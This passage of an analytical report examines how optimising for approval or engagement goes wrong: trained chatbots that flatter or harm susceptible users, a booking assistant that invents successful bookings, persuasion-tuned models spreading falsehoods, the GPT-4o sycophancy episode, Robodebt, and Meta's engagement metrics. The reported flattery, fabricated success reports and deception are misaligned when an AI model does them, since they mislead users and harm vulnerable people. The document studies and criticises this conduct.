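The attempted fixes had mixed results. Making standard safety examples up to three-quarters of the training data did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful replies, but it did improve the chatbot's test scores, which might have falsely reassured a developer. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. It stopped the booking assistant from inventing successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer customers away from booking at all, which is harder to spot. The filter also caught most of the harmful therapy conversations,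 but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

The researchers decided how the susceptible users would respond, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such replies. Its models are also far weaker than today's assistants, and a commercial developer would combine approval with other rewards. The experiment does show that training can find a susceptible group even when the group is small.

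### Models tuned to win customers, votes and attention

A model can be trained in the same way to win over an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tuned two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or story, 20 simulated people compared two versions of the text and picked a favourite. The researchers trained the models on the winning versions and, in a second method, also on the audience's stated reasons.

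The table gives results for the second method. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of the time.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading or false messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
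| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product listing didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

The paper's abstract makes these changes sound larger. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and omits Llama's fall. It also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation, although they are different models.

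El and Zou repeated the work with an audience defined by facts such as age and income instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populism rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average. The link between winning and deceiving therefore depends on who is judging. Simulated judges also can't buy the watch case, discover what it is made of, and complain or send it back, as real customers can.

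In one test, real people compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly what the simulation predicted. This is good evidence that the gain in sales appeal carries over to humans. The test did not measure whether the false claims deceived anyone.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

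OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Training can then favour flattery without anyone deciding that it should. In a hypothetical example, the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks count for a fifth of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for two-fifths, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

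OpenAI's checks before release resembled the ones that failed in the simulations. The model did well on standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

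*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, includes details missing from the company's account. It reports that the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure by the time of the update. Four employees said that users in the trial were more likely to return daily to the version that OpenAI chose. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too eager to keep conversations going.

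ChatGPT continued to flatter users after the rollback. OpenAI had returned to its late-March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic, and only in August did it make a less validating model, GPT-5, the default. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis or made one worse. The April update was also live for only a few days.

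OpenAI has since estimated that in any given week 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% express suicidal intent, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures count people in distress, whatever the cause. Such a small share of users would hardly affect an average rating.

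### What flattery does to real people

Real users sometimes approve of answers that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to find conversations with the chatbot Claude that could distort a person's beliefs, lead them to hand over a moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. In a separate set that users had rated, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got more thumbs-up than average. The study doesn't show whether the same users would have liked a safer answer even more.

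Experiments can separate the effects of flattery from the traits of people who seek it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company choosing between the two chatbots by user ratings of quality or by return visits would have chosen the flattering one.

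But Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, so some of the difference may come from the criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their experiments, people who had a single conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to a neutral one. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because blame and willingness to apologise are different things, but it suggests that neutral and disapproving answers have different effects.

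Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems, on topics the researchers picked because uncritical support could be harmful. Over the three weeks, satisfaction with real-life social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 among users of the flattering chatbot and 5.70 among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot also became relatively more inclined to take personal problems to it instead of to friends and family. But they spent no less time with other people, and their general mood was no worse.

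The evidence that people like flattery is stronger than the evidence that it harms most of them. The measured effects on ordinary users are small and mostly concern attitudes and intentions, and the severe cases come from reporting that can't establish cause. Flattering a user about a quarrel may also harm the other person, who never gets an apology and can't rate the chatbot's answers because they aren't using it.

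### The case for user feedback

Dropping user feedback would throw away information that developers can't easily get elsewhere. OpenAI calls thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The person who asked knows whether a recipe worked or repaired code ran, while a paid rater can often only guess. Users also exposed the GPT-4o problem within days, after OpenAI's own tests had missed it.

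The Claude data partly support this. When people acted on the chatbot's words and then showed regret, for instance after sending a message it had drafted, their conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average, so ratings can pick up harm that users notice. But when people had come to believe something false, their conversations got more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they didn't know they had been misled.

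Paid raters are not a complete solution either, since Williams and colleagues expect models to learn to exploit their weaknesses too. But a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. With users, it can learn what each person wants to hear from their own messages. User feedback is therefore both more informative and easier to abuse. None of these studies measures how much user feedback improves an assistant, so they can't settle how much weight it should get.

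OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that soon goes wrong, but it may not reduce flattery, because people in the three-week experiment felt more understood by the flattering chatbot as time went on. Letting users choose a chatbot's style may not help either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

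OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company measures success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that the company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* still presents record daily and weekly user numbers as evidence of growth.

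People may return to an assistant because it solves their problems or because they can't do without it, so return visits are an ambiguous sign of whether it helps them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may have driven the heavy use, so this doesn't prove that the chatbot harmed them, but it does mean that high usage figures can include people who are doing badly.

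OpenAI has sometimes accepted a loss of users' goodwill. It announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite protests from people who found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day.

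## What public inquiries and court cases revealed

The reporters who described OpenAI's growth targets depended on employees willing to talk, but a royal commission or a court can order people to testify and hand over documents.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a data-matching scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced how the scheme worked and who approved it.

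People on working-age benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office usually had only one figure from each employer, covering up to a year. Software compared the two records and sent a letter about any mismatch. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

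Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and a claimant can earn $100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each extra dollar. A woman claims it for 13 fortnights while unemployed, then stops claiming and works for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year at $2,000 a fortnight. She earns $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year.

| While she was claiming | True record | After averaging |
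|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the software bills her for $5,850. The department could add a 10% penalty.

Averaging income can favour the claimant. A casual worker who earns nothing one fortnight and $400 the next is due an average of $425 a fortnight under these rules, but would be entitled to $450 if her income were averaged to $200 a fortnight. The false debts fell mainly on people who moved in and out of work during the year, such as students and seasonal workers.

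The calculation used division, not machine learning. Better prediction wouldn't have helped, since accurate annual income figures could still produce a false debt. Automation mattered because of the scale it allowed. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by asking the employer for details. At its peak, the new system started about 20,000 reviews a week, and claimants had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier.

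The government adopted the scheme as a budget measure meant to save about $1.2 billion. An uncontested debt counted towards the savings even if the person didn't owe it, much as American tax audits by mail go against taxpayers who don't reply.

The commission's most damaging evidence is about what officials knew. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be lawful. An early briefing to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that reached the cabinet said no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask about the change. Morrison rejected the criticism and said ministers were entitled to rely on their department's advice.

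Later warnings had little effect. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the question didn't reach a court that could have settled it publicly. The government did not concede that such a debt was invalid until November 2019, when a claimant named Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court.

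The Federal Court found that under Robodebt the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid $112 million in a first settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation. The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the commission about their sons, who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

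The scheme also failed at its own goal of saving money. According to figures in the commission's report, it cost the government about $971 million and saved about $406 million. Officials had optimised for forecast savings, which were a poor guide to actual savings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a childcare benefit that covers most of the cost for poorer families and about a third for the richest. For more than a decade, the tax office treated many parents who made small mistakes as fraudsters and reclaimed the whole benefit.

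Suppose childcare costs €15,000 a year and a poor family's benefit covers 90% of it, or €13,500. The parents should pay the other €1,500 but can prove that they paid only €1,000. A proportionate correction would count €14,500 of costs, reduce the benefit to €13,050 and reclaim €450. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family would owe the full €13,500, thirty times as much. A rich family with the same €500 shortfall would owe about €5,000, because its benefit was smaller.

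A parliamentary committee investigated the scandal in 2020 and called its report *Unprecedented Injustice*. It blamed ministers and the tax office, but also parliament, which had demanded toughness on fraud, and the administrative courts, which upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. Political pressure had risen sharply in 2013, after news reports about gangs who brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the tax office's fraud work had to bring in enough money to cover its costs. As with Robodebt, this rewarded officials for reclaiming money, whether or not the parents owed it.

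Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system used machine learning. From 2013, the tax office scored new applications with a risk model trained on earlier correct and incorrect ones. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but, according to Amnesty, weren't told why those applications had scored highly. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Legal residence affects who qualifies, so the tax office may need to know whether a foreign applicant lives in the country legally, but this doesn't justify treating foreigners as more likely to cheat.

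The authority also found that the tax office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after it should have deleted them, and had used nationality when searching for organised fraud. Some of the worst cases started with these searches rather than with the risk model. In 2014, a special team stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven, without establishing that each family had done anything wrong. Many of the families had a second nationality.

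The records show that nationality influenced whom officials investigated, but not how many parents would have avoided investigation if the model had not used it. A model without nationality might still have used other inputs that indicated it. Whichever inputs the model used, high scores ruined families only because of how the tax office then treated them. Under a proportionate rule, the parents in the example would have faced an unfair check and a bill for €450.

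The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000. It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

### South Africa's bank-deposit test

In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, now 370 rand (about $23) a month, for people with no income. Rules adopted in April 2022 made applications online-only and often treated the software's decision as final. The software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. One criterion was whether any money had arrived in the account, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley. Such a test counts a loan as income, as well as money that a neighbour sends for someone else.

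The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group. The grant's budget fell by billions of rands. These totals don't show how many people the deposit test wrongly excluded, because some applicants had an income and other people may have been unable to apply online. But the test's errors with loans and shared accounts all count against applicants and reduce spending.

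In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the rules unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 25 August 2026. Wits University notes that the case doesn't make automated decisions unlawful in themselves.

### What Meta's documents show

All three governments had a financial reason to pay out less or to claim more back. A social media company earns more when people spend more time on its platform, and Meta's internal documents show how that incentive affected the metrics it optimised.

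In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". The *Wall Street Journal*'s *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), based on leaked documents, lists the points the company assigned to each type of interaction. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare 5, and a significant comment 30. A holiday photo with 100 likes would score 100, while a political insult with 10 likes and four long, furious comments would score 130.

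Facebook said it wanted to strengthen ties between friends, which it considered better for people than passively watching videos. The documents also show that the company was worried about a decline in comments and other activity. Its researchers later warned that angry and false material was unusually common among reshared posts. The newspaper reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was reluctant to adopt some proposed fixes if they reduced the interactions the company was counting.

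The *Washington Post*'s *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) reports that Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew many angry emoji were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. In 2020 the company cut the angry emoji's weight in its ranking algorithm to zero. Its researchers found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, while their activity stayed about the same. Facebook had therefore been showing people this material for little or no commercial benefit, although it could hardly have known that before trying the change.

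Reuters reported that jurors at a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026 saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set out goals to raise the time people spent on the app by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that Meta once had such goals but had changed its approach.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, disputed that kind of defence at another trial in August. Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports his testimony that the company designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even at the expense of their mental well-being. He said that if users step away, Meta is "not going to make any money". Béjar left his job there in 2015 and last worked for the company, as a consultant, in 2021, so his testimony is weaker evidence of its current goals.

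Internal research can also make a company look guiltier than the evidence warrants. According to a leaked slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that for most other problems in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both findings come from girls' own views of how Instagram affected them rather than from measurements of its effects.

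Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a 2020 Meta project in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. This criticism has some merit, since people who know they have quit Facebook may report feeling better because they expect to. But Meta could have designed a better study if it wanted to know how Facebook affected its users.

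### The 2026 verdicts

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for enabling child exploitation on its platforms. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed a young woman who had started using them as a child, and awarded her $6 million. The Los Angeles verdict is much more closely related to engagement metrics, because exploitation also depends on messaging and how well a company polices its users.

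In response to the Los Angeles verdict, Meta argued that teenage mental health is too complex to blame on one app, and Google said YouTube was a streaming service, not social media. The judge refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026) and also denied the companies a new trial (Business and Human Rights Centre, *Judge denies Google and Meta bid for new trial*). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and is to submit its detailed arguments later (Jamaica Gleaner, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

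A second Los Angeles trial would have tested similar claims, but Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the jury heard the case. Two plaintiffs had sued the companies over features such as endless scrolling, and jury selection began on 28 October (CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). Meta settled two days later and Snap on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

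### The settlement with the states

A much larger case began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. The states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to maximise the time young people spent there, and had misled the public about the risks. The two sides announced a settlement on 26 August, when Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, was partway through his testimony and Zuckerberg had yet to testify. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved it the same day.

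Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms, according to MLex (2026). Some reports give a total of $18 billion because they include a separate deal with Texas (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). The $17.1 billion maximum would average $1.71 billion a year, about 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

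The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms of the settlement, which apply to users under 18. Only a parent can lift the limits on daily and overnight use.

| Default for under-18s | Initial terms | If other platforms agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours | One hour |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
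| Notifications | None from 10pm to 7am, or from 8am to 3pm in term time | No change announced |

The two-hour daily limit covers Facebook and Instagram together. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that the apps must interrupt a young user after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes. Meta must also hide the number of likes, offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised, and pay an independent auditor to scrutinise it more closely. Most of the terms last ten years, but the daily limit and overnight block initially last five (CyberInsider).

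The limits directly affect how long teenagers spend on the app, but they leave most of the ranking alone. For two hours a day, Meta can still order a teenager's feed by predicted engagement unless the teenager chooses the other option, and most people in the X experiment had kept the default. The limits also don't apply to other companies' apps, so a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok.

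This gives Meta a reason to want its competitors bound too. Gulf News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that, by Meta's account, the states will receive about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok introduce similar limits and together pay the same amount. Meta presented the deal as an extension of its "longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens". It had already introduced separate accounts for teenagers with stricter privacy and content settings, but child safety experts and some former employees regard many of those features as cosmetic.

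### The free-expression objection

Some of Meta's critics think the verdicts were a mistake. Mike Masnick, who calls Meta "a terrible company", argues in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that they threaten every website that hosts other people's posts. Section 230, an American law, generally protects such sites from lawsuits over what their users publish. The plaintiffs avoided it by suing over features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations, and the Los Angeles judge accepted that these were matters of product design.

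Masnick asks readers to imagine Instagram with the same features but nothing to watch except paint drying. Nobody would become addicted, he argues, so the harm must come from the content. Every forum has to put posts in some order, even if it is just newest first. If a court can treat that order as a defective product, Section 230 protects very little. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, also considers arranging posts an editorial decision.

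The thought experiment shows that the features are harmless without engaging content, but not that they make no difference when the content is engaging. A better test would keep the pool of posts the same and change how the app delivers them. The experiments on X come close to this, and in them ranking changed what people saw and, for some, what they believed. Autoplay could likewise keep a tired teenager watching videos that she would otherwise have turned off.

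Masnick's legal worry is harder to answer. A small forum can't afford a trial to prove that its sorting is harmless, and it may remove lawful posts or shut down to avoid one. The settlement avoids part of this problem, because a limit on minutes or notifications applies whatever the posts contain. But the settlement still keeps teenagers from lawful speech for much of the day, and Meta can't apply it without checking ages, which may mean collecting more information about adults too.

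### Why a verdict is not an average effect

The Los Angeles jury decided only whether the companies had harmed one woman. How Instagram and YouTube affect young people in general is a separate question, and its answer could be the opposite.

Suppose an app seriously harms 20 of every 1,000 young users, lowering their well-being by 10 points each on some scale, and raises the well-being of the other 980 by 0.3 points each. The gains total 294 points and the losses 200, so the average user is slightly better off, but each of the 20 could still have a good case in court. A victory for Meta wouldn't have proved that the average effect was zero, because something else might have caused that plaintiff's illness.

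The people who sue aren't a random sample, because they believe that an app harmed them and lawyers have a reason to pursue the clearest cases. Jurors in a civil case need to find only that a claim is more likely true than not, based on the evidence the two sides choose to present. By late 2026, only one trial of this kind with an individual plaintiff had produced a verdict.

A settlement is even harder to interpret, because its size depends on what each side fears. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unlikely or impossible. But even a company that sincerely believed its products were safe would find it worth paying $17 billion to avoid a 10% chance of losing $200 billion. States also have reasons to settle, including the risk of losing on appeal and getting nothing.

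The settlement may eventually lead to better measurements. It sets up an independent research foundation, and Meta will supply data from users who agree to share it for studies of teenage well-being. Teenagers who agree may differ from those who refuse, and data on use alone can't separate Instagram's effect on unhappy teenagers from their tendency to use it more. The settlement also ended the questioning of Meta's executives. Mosseri had only begun to testify, and Zuckerberg had not testified in Oakland.

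## Comparisons with human decisions and simpler rules

Anyone deciding whether to keep an automated system has to judge whether the alternative would be worse, although a jury can find the system harmful without making that comparison. The alternative might be a judge or loan officer working alone, a cruder rule, or the same money spent on helping more people.

### Bail in New York

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines about 555,000 of these decisions, made between 2008 and 2013. State law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. This makes the comparison between judges and machine predictions cleaner than most, because courts record missed court dates directly, while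 arrest records depend on where the police look.

Judges released roughly 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model to predict missed dates from details such as age, charge and criminal record, leaving out race. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed a court date.

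Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which is the selective labels problem again. A judge may have jailed a man with a clean record because the man shouted threats in court, so he might not have behaved like the men with clean records who were released.

To get round this, the researchers used differences in leniency between judges who get similar mixes of cases. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient one releases 900, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict one releases 800, of whom 110 do. Suppose the model then selects 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. The lenient judge released the other 800, so their outcomes are known. If only 85 of them missed court, the model has done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

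This method can only test a model that jails more people than a lenient judge did. To estimate what would happen if the model chose from everybody, the researchers had to fill in outcomes for jailed defendants, using released defendants who looked the same on paper. On that basis, the model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. (The paper's summary describes this as a fall in "crime", but the main outcome is failure to appear. Rearrests, including those for violent crime, also fell in the simulation.)

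These gains didn't depend on jailing more Black and Hispanic defendants. When the researchers made the model release every racial group at the same rate, missed court dates still fell by about 23%. But equal release rates are only one standard of fairness. Other work on New York bail cases has found that a sophisticated algorithm can discriminate against Black defendants even when race isn't among its inputs.

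### What judges did with real scores

The simulation assumes that courts would obey the model, but real judges receive a score and can ignore it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. A formula turned the score into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without it. The judge saw the score and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The interim data cover 1,891 cases.

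| | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and formula disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the formula slightly more often after seeing it, but required cash bail about as often as before.

The randomisation also gets round the missing outcomes. A judge can make two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it, or releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime. If N is the number of people who would behave if released without cash bail, then

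errors = (N − people released who behave) + people released who don't.

Nobody knows N, but it should be about the same in both halves of the trial, so subtracting one total from the other cancels it out. By this measure, the score didn't change the judge's error rate.

Following the formula alone would have produced more errors than the judge made, for both missed court dates and violent crime, largely because the formula recommended unnecessary cash bail more often. A language model of the time also did worse than the judge.

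This comparison differs from the New York one, which may explain why the results seem opposed. Kleinberg and colleagues used a flexible model trained on local cases and compared it with judges at the same release rate, whereas the Dane County formula was harsher than the judge. If most people behave when released, and requiring bail needlessly counts as much as failing to prevent a crime, a harsher policy will tend to make more errors even if it ranks people by risk equally well. The trial is therefore strong evidence against adopting that formula's recommendations, but weaker evidence that the judge was better at identifying who was risky.

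An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), reports suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. It reports no substantial effect on racial differences.

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score. Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that the requirement changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, while missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. By early 2016 more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020).

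An explicit recommendation may influence judges more than the information behind it. Albright (2024) compared Kentucky cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient one increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases. A judge who follows the system's advice to release someone has some protection from blame if that person goes on to commit a violent crime.

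Judges may also ignore a risk score because they have a goal it doesn't measure. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied felony sentencing in Virginia. Scores led to longer sentences for high-risk defendants and shorter ones for low-risk defendants, without clear evidence of less reoffending. Judges were more lenient with young defendants despite their high risk, consistent with the long-standing view that youth makes a person less blameworthy. A study that counted this leniency as a prediction error would underrate the judges.

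Risk scores have sometimes changed what happens to defendants. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked just before and just after a large Texas county adopted a risk score. After the change, more were released without having to pay and fewer stayed in jail, apparently because of changes for poor defendants. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from a review of the research that scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing overall. Many judges overrode the scores, unlike the doctors who hardly corrected the health-care score, and the review found little evidence on when overriding helps.

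### Mortgages with and without a loan officer

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, a 2019 working paper by the economists Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace, compares real automated and face-to-face lending decisions on American mortgages. They published a revised version in 2022.

Their method relies on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that guarantee many mortgages against default. The companies base the lender's fee for this guarantee on the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value. Since the lender doesn't bear the risk of default, that risk can't justify charging different interest rates to two borrowers in the same category.

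In the 2019 version, Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home, or about $237 in the first year on a $300,000 loan. They paid 0.036 points more when refinancing. The gap was about 40% smaller at lenders that took applications online and used algorithms than at face-to-face lenders.

The revised version is less favourable to the algorithms. For loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was similar at both kinds of lender. Between 2009 and 2015, online lenders had smaller gaps on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency. In 2018 and 2019, they also had smaller gaps on refinancing of such loans.

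The result for approvals was clearer. The 2019 version estimated that discrimination caused lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million applications from Black and Latino people between 2009 and 2015, but found no such discrimination at the online lenders. However, people choose where to apply, so online applicants may differ from others in ways the data don't record.

The profit motive could explain the difference between approvals and prices. A lender loses money by turning away a good borrower, so using software to avoid a loan officer's prejudice can help both lender and borrower. But a lender gains by charging more to someone who won't shop around, and the economists suggest this as one reason for the price gap. If Black and Latino borrowers compare fewer offers or have fewer lenders nearby, software that sets prices for profit can charge them more without any prejudice.

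### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A simpler alternative to making predictions about each person may be to make them about places. In 2012, Wisconsin launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, absences and family income, to predict who would finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked its predictions for about 215,000 pupils.

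| Label | Share of pupils | Finished high school on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | 83% | 97% |

The system clearly sorted pupils by risk, but it was badly calibrated, and the size of the error differed between groups. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80%, the predicted chance was about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for non-white pupils. A school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk, highest first, would have reached these white pupils first, although both groups needed help equally.

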